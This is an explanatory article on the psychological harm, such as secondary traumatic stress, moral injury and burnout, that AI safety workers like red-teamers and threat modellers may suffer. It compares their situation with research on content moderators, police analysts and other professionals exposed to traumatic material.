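# Psychological Hazards of Working on Catastrophe and Extreme Suffering, and How to Protect AI Safety Staff

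## What are secondary traumatic stress and moral injury?

Secondary traumatic stress and moral injury are two kinds of psychological harm that people can suffer through their work. Secondary traumatic stress (STS) resembles post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a diagnosis marked by intrusive memories, avoidance, negative mood and beliefs, and heightened arousal after trauma. In STS, the trauma happened to somebody else. Moral injury is lasting guilt, shame or loss of trust after a person does, fails to prevent or witnesses something that violates their moral beliefs. The idea of STS grew out of concern for trauma therapists, and moral injury out of the treatment of combat veterans. Researchers have since applied both ideas to nurses, police analysts and content moderators (workers who decide whether material posted online breaks the rules). In the last few years they have begun to ask about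 people who work on AI safety.

### Three jobs in AI safety

AI safety work aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and some of its jobs require people to dwell on terrible things. Three imagined workers show how much those jobs differ.

One of them is a red-teamer, who tests an AI system by acting as an adversary and trying to make it produce harmful output or behaviour. She spends her day playing a child abuser in conversation with a chatbot, to find out whether it would help one. When the chatbot produces something harmful, she reads it, records how harmful it is, and starts again. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues call this "interactional labor" in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025). Unlike a content moderator, who looks at material other people have made, a red-teamer helps to make it. *AURA* (2024), a study of people whose work on AI exposes them to harmful content, also treats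 red-teaming as a new role that differs from the older ones.

An analyst at another organisation does threat modelling, which means working out the steps by which a system could cause or enable serious harm, and how likely each step is. He models an attack that would kill a great many people. He spends part of the week reading reports on past attacks and the rest imagining one that hasn't happened.

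The third worker is a researcher who studies s-risks, or risks of suffering on a scale far larger than any that has existed on Earth. She may never see a disturbing image or transcript in her work, but she has to imagine such a future well enough to reason about it. She also believes it could happen, which a novelist imagining something equally grim doesn't have to.

So the red-teamer sees distressing material and acts it out, the analyst reads some and imagines the rest, and the s-risk researcher imagines it and believes what they imagine. Woodhams and Duran (2024) point out in *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* that most studies of STS have sampled relatives of survivors or professionals who work with survivors directly. People in all three jobs are further removed from survivors.

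### The conditions and who named them

The psychologist Charles Figley first described secondary traumatisation, according to *Seeking balance between contradictory experiences*, an article on therapists who treat survivors of sexual violence. He meant the stress of helping people who are suffering or traumatised, which he compared to ["secondhand smoke"] in an interview with Tulane University. He also wanted a kinder name for it, so he titled the book he edited *Compassion Fatigue* (Figley, 1995) and used the phrase interchangeably with STS. *Personal trauma history and secondary traumatic stress in mental health professionals*, a later systematic review, treats compassion fatigue as STS and burnout combined. A finding about "compassion fatigue" can therefore refer to STS alone or to STS combined with burnout, so STS is the safer term.

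Vicarious trauma is a lasting change for the worse in a person's beliefs about themselves, other people and the world after repeated exposure to others' trauma. McCann and Pearlman introduced the idea in 1990 in *Vicarious traumatization*, also with therapists in mind. They traced a therapist's reaction to both the painful material that clients bring and the beliefs and expectations that the therapist already holds, so on their account the same story can harm two people differently.

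Burnout is exhaustion, cynicism and reduced effectiveness caused by chronic work stress, whether or not the work involves traumatic material. *Interventions to address empathy-based stress in mental health workers*, a scoping review, takes its definition from the psychologist Christina Maslach and notes that researchers first identified burnout in the caring professions. It also warns that authors often use these terms interchangeably and that it is unclear how far the conditions differ. One response has been the umbrella term "empathy-based stress", which covers STS, compassion fatigue and vicarious trauma. *All Day, Every Day, Listening to Trauma* credits the term to Rauvola and colleagues.

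Moral injury has a separate history. In *Moral Injury*, Jonathan Shay (2014) says he apparently coined the term in mental health. For 20 years Shay was the psychiatrist of a Boston programme for Vietnam veterans, and he drew the idea from his patients' stories and from the *Iliad*, in which Agamemnon publicly dishonours his best commander, Achilles. He defines moral injury as a betrayal of what's right, by someone who holds legitimate authority, in a high-stakes situation, and all three parts are required.

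Litz, Stein and colleagues (2009), in *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans*, instead trace moral injury to committing, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that go against one's deepest moral beliefs, so the wrongdoer may be the injured person. The red-teamer could have this kind of injury if playing the abuser leaves her feeling that she has done something vile. Her injury would be closer to the kind Shay describes if her employer promised to fix whatever her team found and then released the model unfixed.

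In *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder*, VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues (2025) define moral injury much more broadly, as persistent distress from any experience that threatens a person's sense of right and wrong, or of the goodness of themselves, other people, institutions or higher powers. If the distress passes, they call it moral distress. The experience need not involve wrongdoing, and they allow that witnessing an earthquake could be enough. An s-risk researcher who had lost all faith in the goodness of the world might qualify under this definition, but not under the two older ones, because nobody has yet committed the acts that trouble her. The narrower sense seems more useful for thinking about work, since it keeps moral injury distinct from despair.

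*Glossary of terms* notes that moral injury is not a diagnosis in either the World Health Organization's classification of diseases or the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). Litz and colleagues said in 2009 that they were not arguing for a new diagnostic category. In September 2025, however, the Association widened an existing DSM entry, "Religious or Spiritual Problem", to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". The Human Flourishing Program (2025), a Harvard group that worked for the change, describes the change as a way to recognise that moral struggles deserve clinical attention without calling them an illness.

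The remaining term, anticipatory distress, means fear, grief or intrusive imagery about a harm expected in the future. It is a descriptive term, not a diagnosis. It is needed here because Figley, McCann and Pearlman, Shay and Litz all wrote about events that had already happened.

### How the conditions overlap in one person

Suppose the red-teamer has been at her job for four months. Phrases she typed in character come back to her in the evenings, and she has stopped taking her nephew to the swimming pool because it sets them off. This intrusion and avoidance are tied to the material and point to STS. She has also come to assume that any adult who is friendly to a child wants something. If that change of belief lasts, it indicates vicarious trauma. She is ashamed of how fluently she now plays the part, and this shame may turn into moral injury. Two colleagues have left and nobody has replaced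 them, and she is worn out and sarcastic about the whole project. That is burnout, which can also develop in jobs that involve no disturbing material. On bad nights she pictures what real abusers might do with next year's models, which is anticipatory distress.

Real cases are harder to classify. If she also sleeps badly and snaps at people, those symptoms fit nearly everything on the list. The PTSD criteria include exaggerated negative beliefs about the world and persistent guilt or shame, so they cover much of vicarious trauma and some of moral injury. How quickly the symptoms developed may help a little in telling STS from vicarious trauma. *Compassion satisfaction, burnout, and secondary traumatic stress in UK therapists* describes STS as a reaction that comes on suddenly and vicarious trauma as one that builds over several clients.

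Researchers disagree about whether moral injury involves heightened arousal, a state of constant alert. In the studies of veterans that Litz and colleagues reviewed, exposure to atrocities was associated with intrusive memories and avoidance, but apparently not with heightened arousal. Shay, who defines moral injury differently, holds that the body responds to betrayal by a leader as if it were a physical attack.

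STS resembles PTSD less closely than the definitions suggest. *Latent structure of secondary traumatic stress* (Živanović and Vukčević Marković, 2020) used a questionnaire to test which STS symptoms occurred together in 270 people working with refugees in Serbia. Intrusion and avoidance formed distinct groups, but the remaining symptoms, of mood, belief and arousal, formed a single group, while the current PTSD criteria divide them into two.

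The conditions are easier to tell apart by their causes than by their symptoms. If the red-teamer's employer halved her workload but kept the material the same, her burnout should ease, but her STS might well not. Moving her to spreadsheet work at the same punishing pace should have the opposite effect. Neither change would obviously do much about the shame.

### What the DSM-5 counts as exposure

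A person can have every symptom of PTSD and still not have PTSD, because the diagnosis begins with what happened to them. SAMHSA's *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for PTSD* (2014), from the US agency for substance abuse and mental health, reproduces the rules in the manual's fifth edition. There must be "actual or threatened death, serious injury, or sexual violence", and the person must have met it in one of four ways:

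- They lived through it.
- They witnessed it in person as it happened to others.
- They learned that it happened to a close relative or friend. (If the event was a death or the threat of one, it must have been violent or accidental.)
- They had repeated or extreme exposure to "aversive details" of it. The manual's examples are first responders who collect human remains and police officers who hear the details of child abuse again and again.

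Under the last route, criterion A4, exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures does not count unless it is work related. A content moderator who watches recordings of killings all day can therefore meet the criterion, unlike someone who watches them outside work. Epocrates' *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2024) shows that the manual's later text revision keeps both the rule and the exception.

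The fifth edition of the DSM excludes people who saw a traumatic event only on television, but its criterion A4 covers workers who encounter the consequences of trauma as part of their duties. *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in the DSM-5* (Pai, Suris and North, 2017) explains the reason for this distinction. The previous edition did not say whether seeing an event in the media counted as witnessing it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers could therefore treat almost anyone in the United States as exposed, and one estimate put "probable PTSD" from the attacks at 4% of the population, or about 11 million people.

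Besides exposure, a PTSD diagnosis requires at least one symptom of intrusion, one of avoidance, two of negative beliefs or mood, and two of heightened arousal. The symptoms must last more than a month, cause significant distress or impairment, and not result from a substance or another medical condition.

We can infer from A4's wording which of the three workers could meet it, but this is not an official ruling.

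The analyst has the strongest case for meeting the criterion, at least for the part of the week when he reads about real attacks. Woodhams and Duran argue that crime and intelligence analysts "would certainly meet" it even though their exposure is entirely indirect, because they go through detailed material on murder, torture and sexual assault, often daily. An analyst who reads case files of past massacres as often is in much the same position. The attack he invents does not count, because it has not happened and Pai and colleagues read the definition as requiring an immediate threat to life or of physical injury.

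It is harder to show that the red-teamer meets A4, although her work sounds worse. A4 requires exposure to details of a traumatic event, and if the model made up the abuse, there was no event. The criteria don't mention fabricated material. A clinician might accept a looser reading on the grounds that a convincing fake is as aversive as the real thing, but the wording of A4 doesn't clearly support it. Her case is much stronger if she also reviews records or images of real abuse, or if she tests the model with accounts taken from real cases.

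The s-risk researcher almost certainly does not meet the criterion, unless her work also involves records of actual atrocities. If she has nightmares and cannot concentrate, she may well need treatment, but a clinician would have to consider other diagnoses. STS has a looser exposure requirement than PTSD. Woodhams and Duran report that specialists agree it can occur without repeated or extreme exposure, though it must still stem from other people's trauma.

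### How the questionnaires work

Few of the studies behind later sections diagnosed anybody. They mostly handed out questionnaires and counted how many people scored above some line.

The Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale (STSS) has 17 items and was originally designed for social workers with traumatised clients. People rate how often they had each symptom in the past seven days, from 1 (never) to 5 (very frequently), so totals run from 17 to 85. Živanović and Vukčević Marković give the usual bands: up to 27 means little or no STS, 28 to 37 mild, 38 to 43 moderate, 44 to 48 high, and 49 or more severe. The common cut-off, 38, is meant to signal that somebody should act.

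A score of 38 is easy to reach. Someone who gives the second-lowest answer to thirteen items and the middle answer to the other four will score 38. It is also possible to answer "never" to all five intrusion items and still score above 38 on avoidance and arousal alone, although a PTSD diagnosis requires at least one intrusive symptom. The scale is also based on the fourth edition of the DSM, so it lacks the symptoms that the fifth edition added.

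The Professional Quality of Life Scale (ProQOL) developed out of an earlier self-test for compassion fatigue. It has 30 items and gives separate scores for STS (which it also calls compassion fatigue), burnout, and compassion satisfaction, meaning the reward people get from helping. The Impact of Event Scale-Revised (IES-R) has 22 items on how much a particular event has troubled someone over the past week, each scored from 0 to 4. Researchers built it for people who had been through an event themselves and later borrowed it for STS. Grundlingh, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Secondary distress in violence researchers*, used both scales with interviewers in Uganda who asked children about violence, and give cut-offs of 33 for the IES-R and 56 for the ProQOL. (The 56 belongs to a standardised score with an average of 50. Ten items rated from 1 to 5 could not add up to it.)

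Grundlingh and colleagues state that such a cut-off marks the score at which a person should go for further assessment. The questionnaire cannot replace that assessment. It covers only seven days, so it cannot show that symptoms have lasted a month, and the total score does not establish that the person had a qualifying exposure, that their life is impaired, or that their bad sleep comes from work rather than another cause, such as a new baby. Pai and colleagues make a related criticism of PTSD research, where many self-report scales never tie the symptoms to a traumatic event. A finding that 31% of people scored above the cut-off does not mean that 31% have PTSD, though press reports and even abstracts sometimes present it that way.

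Some of these scales also fit AI safety staff poorly. An s-risk researcher who fills in the IES-R has no past event to answer about, and a red-teamer who takes the STSS has no clients. Vicarious trauma has its own scale, but Grundlingh and colleagues found no established cut-off score for that scale. Moral injury has too many scales. VanderWeele and colleagues cite a review that counted 22 measures in military populations alone.

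## How can material met only at a desk cause trauma symptoms?

An analyst who reads about a massacre is in no danger, and the danger to the people in his file ended months or years ago. An explanation of his symptoms has to show how danger in someone else's past can come to feel like a current threat to him. Woodhams and Duran offer such an explanation for police analysts and content moderators. They start from Anke Ehlers and David Clark's *A cognitive model of posttraumatic stress disorder* (2000), which is about people who went through the trauma themselves.

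### Ehlers and Clark's model

Many people who have symptoms after a trauma recover within months, but some keep them for years. Ehlers and Clark propose that symptoms persist when a person processes the event in a way that leaves a sense of serious, current threat. For example, a driver who broke her wrist in a collision with a lorry on a wet night might keep having symptoms if she still feels in serious danger.

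Part of the threat comes from her appraisals, meaning what she concludes from the crash and its aftermath. If she thinks "I'm not fit to drive" rather than "I was unlucky that night", every journey seems dangerous, not just the one on which she crashed. The conclusion can also be moral, and *Cognitive therapy for moral injury in post-traumatic stress disorder*, which restates the model, gives "I'm a bad person" as an example.

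The rest of the threat comes from the memory itself. People normally store a memory with its context, by theme and by period of life. In the middle of a crash, though, the driver may take in headlights, noise and the smell of petrol without much of their meaning. Psychologists call this data-driven rather than conceptual processing. It leaves a memory that is rich in sensation but poorly connected to everything else she knows, including the fact that she survived. She also comes to associate those sensations strongly with one another and with fear, and she notices anything like them more readily. Even a loose resemblance, such as headlights on a wet street, can bring the crash back as if it were happening now. If she doesn't realise that the headlights set it off, she can't learn that they are harmless.

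Her ways of coping all make sense at the time, but according to the model, they keep the symptoms going because they stop both the appraisals and the memory from changing. When she pushes the memory away (thought suppression), it tends to return more often. When she goes over and over why it happened (rumination), she becomes more convinced of her worst conclusions. She stops driving after dark, so she never has the uneventful drive that would prove her wrong.

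Beierl, Böllinghaus and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive paths from trauma to posttraumatic stress disorder*, tested the model on 700 people who came to a London emergency department after an assault or a road collision. Within about ten days of the event, they asked participants how they had processed it. They asked about appraisals, memories and coping at one month, and about symptoms at six months. With gender and type of trauma included in both analyses, the factors in the model explained 52% of the variation in symptoms at six months, while symptoms at two weeks explained 40%. The severity of people's injuries did not predict their symptoms.

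That is good support for a psychological theory, although prediction doesn't prove cause. Every participant had also been in physical danger. The study measured suppression, rumination and emotional numbing on a single scale, so it can't show which of them is harmful.

### Woodhams and Duran's extension

Woodhams and Duran argue that each step can also happen to someone who was never there. They base their account of appraisal on the volume and variety of the material. In 18 months as a crime analyst, Woodhams encountered the details of hundreds of sexual offences. A survivor may learn to fear one kind of place, but an analyst reads about offences in homes, schools, taxis and parks, at all hours and against all sorts of people. Digital forensics analysts told interviewers that "there is nowhere that is actually completely safe".

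Woodhams and Duran's account of memory is more speculative. The driver can place her crash within her own life, but the analyst did not live through the event in his file. They suggest that he may therefore struggle to place it in time, and that a memory poorly placed in time is easier to trigger. One could object that he does have a time and place for it, because he worked on the file at his desk on a particular day. Whether that context protects him is an open question.

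They then add several factors that Ehlers and Clark's model leaves out or treats only briefly:

- **Mental imagery.** An analyst who pictures a scene may draw on places he knows, which ties a stranger's trauma to his own memories and gives it more ways to come back. People differ a lot in how vividly they picture things.
- **Emotion regulation.** Acceptance, problem solving and reappraisal (finding another way to see the event) should help. Rumination and the suppression of emotion should hurt.
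- **Sleep.** Poor sleep affects how people store memories and control their emotions, and a person on constant alert sleeps poorly.
- **Social support.** Supportive company helps fear to fade. However, a frightened person finds it harder to read other people's minds and to trust them, and so gets less out of company. Confidentiality and deadlines make this worse.

They also suspect that new recruits who firmly believe the world is just are at greater risk, because the work contradicts that belief every day.

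### One day with a violent file

Suppose the threat-modelling analyst is studying a past attack at a railway station. He opens a folder expecting written reports, but the first item is a video with sound. He takes in the noise and movement before he knows what he is watching, which is an example of data-driven processing.

He spends the rest of the morning building a timeline from witness statements, which is much more conceptual work. The statements say little about the station hall, so without meaning to he pictures the one he walks through every day, and this imagery links the attack to his own commute. It is his fourth such file this month, and by lunchtime he is thinking that any crowd is a target, an appraisal that implies a continuing danger. When a colleague asks how he's doing, he says he's fine because he has a deadline.

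On the way home he hears a station announcement, and for a few seconds he feels as if he is back in the recording, with his heart racing. He forces the thought away and leaves by a side exit, which he will use from now on. He can't tell his partner about the file because it is confidential. In bed he keeps wondering why nobody stopped the attacker, and he sleeps for only four hours. On Wednesday he opens the folder again, tired and less able to control his reactions.

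One evening like this is not a disorder. The model is about what happens if someone keeps using the side exit and having bad nights for weeks. The day is invented, but it draws on reactions reported in research. Woodhams and Duran take reports of intrusive memories, suppression and avoidance from studies including *Impact of traumatic material on professionals*, which is based on 40 interviews with analysts and investigators in Britain, elsewhere in Europe, and Canada.

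### How strong the evidence is for each link

A cross-sectional study measures everything at once, so if it finds that people with vivid imagery have more flashbacks, the flashbacks may have made the imagery vivid. A longitudinal study follows people over time and can show which came first. Of the 62 studies that Cullen and Duran (2026) reviewed in *Exposure to traumatic material in criminal justice analysts and investigators*, only two were longitudinal. The table combines their review with the evidence that Woodhams and Duran cite and the test by Beierl and colleagues.

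| Link to symptoms | Longitudinal evidence | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening appraisals, disjointed memories | Yes, in injured survivors | Analysts describe similar beliefs and flashbacks in interviews |
| Memory with no place in one's own life | None | None; Woodhams and Duran's reasoning |
| Rumination | Yes, in survivors, including one study with a measure from before an earthquake | Cross-sectional studies of PTSD |
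| Thought suppression | Only as part of a combined scale | Mixed cross-sectional results |
| Vivid imagery | None outside the laboratory | Laboratory studies; one survey of analysts |
| Emotion regulation | In survivors, almost always with measures taken only after the trauma | A survey of 73 Canadian investigators |
| Poor sleep | Two studies of soldiers, with rough measures of sleep | A common complaint among analysts, but no formal test of its link to other symptoms |
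| Support at work | One three-year study of law enforcement staff | Surveys of investigators of online child abuse |

Duran and Woodhams surveyed 99 analysts and investigators in *Associations between individual cognitive factors mode of exposure and depression symptoms*. Vivid imagery, avoidance of intrusive thoughts and belief in a just world were all associated with depression, as their own model would suggest, but the outcome was depression rather than secondary traumatic stress (STS). A laboratory study gives some further support for the role of imagery. In *Fewer intrusive memories in aphantasia*, Keogh, Wicken and Pearson (2023) found that people without visual imagery had fewer intrusive memories after watching distressing film than people with it.

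Suppression has the weakest support of the familiar links. Ehlers and Clark cite studies in which pushing thoughts away went with worse symptoms, but other researchers have found that people with PTSD are worse than others at keeping memories out of mind, so successful suppression might even protect people. Woodhams and Duran leave it out of their diagram for this reason. Rumination has much better support, though it may not always be harmful. *Vicarious Trauma, Rumination, and Vicarious Post-Traumatic Growth* (Joy and Thomas, 2026), another cross-sectional study, distinguished intrusive from deliberate rumination in 278 mental health professionals. Deliberate rumination helped explain the link between vicarious trauma and personal growth.

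Evidence conflicts on whether people get worse with time in the job, as they should if memories and frightening conclusions pile up with each file. *Ongoing Exposure to Distressing Material is Associated with Worsening Mental Health* (2026) reports that 21 new British law enforcement staff, interviewed over their first 18 months, described growing signs of PTSD, depression and burnout. In *Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener*, however, content moderators who had worked for the company longer reported less secondary traumatic stress. Perhaps they had got used to the material, or perhaps the worst affected had left.

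The model may also explain the wrong condition. *Protecting the protectors*, by Lee, Conway and colleagues, found much higher rates of depression and anxiety than normal among 661 British investigators of child sexual abuse material, but no such rise in PTSD. This doesn't refute Woodhams and Duran, who expect the same mechanisms to cause depression and anxiety. But Ehlers and Clark wrote about fear, and if desk work mostly leads to depression, appraisals of loss and unfairness may matter more than appraisals of danger.

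### What the model predicts about text, sound and surprise

These are predictions, and the few studies that bear on them are small and cross-sectional.

**Video should be worse than text.** It leaves a memory with more sensory detail, so more cues can trigger it. This prediction is uncertain, because readers form their own mental images. Text may also demand more thought, and theories disagree about whether that helps or harms. Ehlers and Clark's model implies that deeper conceptual processing protects people. But Pearson, Ross and Webster found in an experiment that extra context led to more intrusive memories, and Woodhams and Duran also list deep engagement as a risk. If deep engagement does increase risk, a reader with vivid mental imagery who studies a detailed statement for hours could be affected more than someone who glances at a short clip.

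**Video with sound should be worse than silent video.** Woodhams and Duran predict more harm when people both see and hear the material. Cullen and Duran list using video sound as a risk factor in a study of 28 investigators by Perez and colleagues. This is part of the case for tools that mute or blur material. The model does not clearly predict whether silent video is worse than sound alone.

**Unexpected material should be worse than expected material.** A person who knows what is coming has a better chance of processing it conceptually. In some police units, one analyst reviews a case before handing it to another and can warn them about it. Analysts say they value such preparation. Harms's thesis on 45 American investigators also identified unexpected viewing as a risk. Warnings can't cover everything, since an analyst may see an image on a colleague's screen across the room. A red-teamer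 has a similar problem because she knows that the chatbot may produce something vile, but not what or when.

### Acting harmfully towards a simulated person

Neither model deals with workers who also act out the harm, as red-teamers do. The closest experiment is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's work in the 1960s. In Milgram's experiments, many people obeyed instructions to give a stranger severe electric shocks, not knowing that the stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake.

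Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, had 34 participants test a virtual woman's memory for pairs of words in a room-sized virtual-reality display. They told participants from the start that she was a computer character. She gave 20 wrong answers in 32 trials, and after each one the participant had to turn up the voltage and press a shock button. Twenty-three participants saw and heard her throughout. She complained more and more, demanded to stop, and near the end slumped forward and went silent. The other 11 saw her only during a brief introduction, after which her answers appeared as text and she never protested.

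The researchers recorded heart rate and skin conductance (a measure of arousal), asked about bodily feelings before and after, and noted who withdrew. They also timed how long people hesitated before calling her silence a wrong answer, which meant another shock.

| | Saw and heard her (23 people) | Text only (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before the last shock | 6 | 0 |
| Stopped or wanted to stop | 12 | 1 |
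| Mean heart rate at rest, early in the task and at the end | 70, 74, 78 | 78, 82, 79 |
| Median hesitation at her first silence near the end | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

Skin conductance was also higher in people who could see her, and the difference appeared at the later shocks, when she was protesting. Eight of them read the question again when she stopped answering, as though she might not have heard. Some said afterwards that they had to keep reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening. Five of the 12 who had wanted to stop knew Milgram's work well, but a statistical check found no significant effect of that knowledge.

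The experiment doesn't show that text is safe. The text group had no picture, no voice and no protests, so nobody can tell which absence kept them calm. Slater and colleagues say they don't know how written protests would have affected people. A red-teamer's chatbot may well write long protests in character.

The experiment does show that people can know for certain that a victim is unreal and still become stressed by hurting her. It doesn't show that such stress turns into lasting symptoms. The task lasted about ten minutes, the researchers tried to keep any distress temporary, and the virtual woman reappeared at the end to say that she was fine. A red-teamer may play a role for months without such reassurance. If she comes to believe that only a bad person could play it so well, she has made the kind of appraisal that, in Ehlers and Clark's model, keeps symptoms going.

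## How often does harm occur in people who review or study atrocity?

Ehlers and Clark's model explains how a person at a desk could develop trauma symptoms, but not how often this happens. Published estimates vary widely. Among Canadian lawyers, 13% had PTSD over an eight-month period, while a doctor in Nairobi classed 81% of a group of former Facebook moderators as having severe PTSD. Lawyers and moderators do different work, but much of the gap probably comes from whom the researchers included and how they assessed PTSD.

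### Content moderators

*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) cites an estimate that the content moderation industry was worth $8 billion in 2024, but finds only a few recent studies of moderators' well-being and little agreement on what such studies should measure.

Spence and colleagues ran one of the first large surveys of content moderators, reported in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024). They recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and asked them to pass the survey on to colleagues. The survey included the CORE-10, a ten-item questionnaire about distress in the past week, scored from 0 to 40. Of the 188 people who completed it, 34.6% scored in the moderate-to-severe range and only 6.9% in the healthy range. Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored higher than those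 who saw it less than once a month.

Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation to that survey, and moderators harmed by the job may have been more likely to answer. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, therefore repeated it at a single company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. Of its roughly 200 moderators, 160 took part. They were younger than the first group and newer to the job. Most were men, and most lived in Asia. This time 24.4% had moderate-to-severe distress. Even if all 40 non-respondents were well, the rate across the company would be about 20%. If all 40 were in distress, it would be about 40%.

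Spence and DeMarco also found that moderators with more exposure had more symptoms, which they call a dose-response effect, but the difference seems to be mainly between daily exposure and anything less frequent. After adjusting for age, sex, location and time in the job, moderators with daily exposure scored 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those with weekly or monthly exposure, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw distressing material less often. The two less exposed groups therefore differed by only about 0.2 points. Scores for secondary trauma followed the same pattern. Of the 46 people with daily exposure, 16 scored in the non-clinical range, compared with 75 of the other 114.

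Exposure can't be the whole explanation, though. The 160 moderators averaged 10.7 on the CORE-10, while adults in a general-population study that Spence and DeMarco cite averaged 4.7. Moderators without daily exposure averaged about 9, by a rough calculation from their figures, which is still nearly double the general-population average. Youth may account for some of this difference. In a study of British students, 17.2% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, not very far below the moderators' 24.4%.

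In the first survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant once Spence and colleagues also adjusted for whether moderators had supportive coworkers, heard how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. They conclude that a good working environment protects people. That may well be true, but distressed moderators may also withdraw from their coworkers, and Spence and colleagues concede that feeling bad about breaks could be a symptom of distress rather than a cause. If so, adjusting for it removes part of the harm they set out to measure.

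Neither survey included a comparison group or measured PTSD specifically, but *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) did both. It surveyed 166 moderators who worked for contractors and were recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. It also studied 45 people in the United States, some of them moderators and the rest a comparison group of data labellers and technical support staff who did not expect to see much graphic content. Trained evaluators gave everyone in the American group a diagnostic interview, which is much better evidence than a questionnaire.

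About 26% of the moderators in each sample scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for probable PTSD, and 42% to 49% scored above the one for depression. In the American interviews, the moderators' PTSD symptoms were on average 1.5 standard deviations more severe than the comparison group's, a very large difference. The moderators were also about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, though the study was so small that the true ratio could be much lower or higher. They were about twice as likely to have had major depression at some point in their lives. The job may have caused it, or people with a history of depression may have been more likely to end up in the job.

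The most alarming figures come from a lawsuit by former Facebook moderators, whose lawyers filed medical reports with a court in Nairobi in December 2024. The moderators had worked for Samasource (now Sama), a Meta contractor, between 2019 and 2023. According to Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*, 144 of the 185 claimants volunteered for assessment by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. He classed 81% of those 144 as having severe PTSD. Odongo (2026), in *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, adds that their symptoms had lasted at least a year after they left the job, and that at least 40 of the moderators were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication.

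A doctor made these assessments, so they are better evidence about each individual than a score on an online form. They are much weaker evidence of how common PTSD is among moderators, because everyone assessed had joined a lawsuit about being harmed. The 81% figure may be too high even for the claimants. It amounts to about 117 people, who would be 63% of the 185 claimants if none of those who weren't assessed had severe PTSD.

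The job was also harsh in ways that had little to do with the images. Odongo reports pay of about $2.20 an hour, a limit of 50 seconds per item, and confidentiality agreements that kept people from talking to their families. All 260 moderators at the Nairobi site lost their jobs in 2023. Kanyanya nevertheless concluded that moderating was the main cause of their medical conditions. Meta declined to comment on the medical reports, but said that its contracts with such firms set expectations about counselling, training and pay. The dispute continues, and Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, describes new calls in November 2026 for compensation and for investigations into the companies.

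The Kenyan diagnoses show that a large number of people from one workplace became seriously ill. The director of Foxglove, a non-profit organisation that supports the claim, went further and told CNN that the work "inflicts lifelong PTSD on almost everyone who moderates it", but about three quarters of the moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study scored below the PTSD cut-off. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman in Barcelona with no psychiatric history who developed PTSD after five years as a moderator. She had daily panic attacks and was terrified for her son's safety, and medication and psychological treatment helped only partly.

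### Investigators, human rights workers and lawyers

Investigators of child sexual abuse material see much of what moderators see, but they examine it as evidence and may spend far longer on it. Woodhams and Duran cite research in which 25% of a US task force on internet crimes against children reported high levels of secondary traumatic stress (STS). Lee and colleagues' British survey, by contrast, found no unusual rise in PTSD.

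The choice of comparison group matters in studies of police because, as *Practices and Policies Around Wellness*, an article about the American task force, notes, police in general already have more traumatic stress than other citizens. Most research on traumatic stress in police concerns officers who face physical danger. An investigator who spent ten years on patrol before moving to a desk job may have developed some of his symptoms on patrol. The number of published papers can also overstate the amount of independent evidence, because several of the studies in *Wellbeing Among Police Personnel Investigating Online Child Sexual Abuse*, a scoping review, used the same datasets.

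Human rights workers document killings and torture, interview survivors and bring cases to court. *Mental Health Functioning in the Human Rights Field* describes an online survey of 346 current and former human rights workers. On a standard questionnaire, 19.4% met the criteria for PTSD and another 18.8% fell just short, while 14.7% met the criteria for depression. The survey had no comparison group. Human rights work can also put people in danger themselves, so some of the 19.4% may have developed symptoms from that danger rather than from reading and listening.

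For lawyers, Woodhams and Duran cite the Canadian figure of 13% over eight months. This cumulative rate counts anyone who had PTSD at some point in the period, so the rate on any single day was probably lower. Spence and DeMarco summarise a systematic review by Iversen and Robertson, which found that secondary trauma was common in lawyers with traumatised clients, and more common in those with more exposure or a personal history of trauma.

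*Secondary traumatic stress and psychological distress among responders* (Çınaroğlu and Yılmazer, 2026) combined studies of rescuers, health workers and volunteers who responded to the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, which killed more than 50,000 people there. Across three studies, 14.5% of responders had probable PTSD, with a plausible range from 8.5% to 21.5%. The rate reported for moderators is almost twice as high, which is surprising because moderators watch recordings in an office, while the responders were at the disaster. Seeing such material every day for years could make moderation more harmful than it looks, but the studies also used different questionnaires and recruited people in different ways, which may explain much of the difference.

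### Researchers

Moderators often have between 10 and 30 seconds to decide about an item, whereas researchers read slowly, reread the same material, and think about what it means. This makes researchers the closest match to AI safety staff who analyse transcripts or build threat models, although hardly anyone has measured how this kind of research affects the people who do it.

Bennett, Di Cara and Winstone (2025), in *Understanding and supporting the mental health and professional quality of life*, surveyed 254 UK academics who study mental health, using an adapted version of the Professional Quality of Life scale (ProQOL). The academics' research material can include graphic case reports, autopsies and interviews with people in distress. Bennett and colleagues advertised the survey in spring 2024 on social media and by email to universities and research networks.

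According to the survey, researchers' secondary traumatic stress and burnout scores matched those of psychologists in New Zealand during the Covid-19 pandemic and exceeded those of Italian hospital staff at its peak. *Do no harm*, the University of Bristol's policy summary of the survey, lists "high levels of burnout and secondary trauma" first among its findings.

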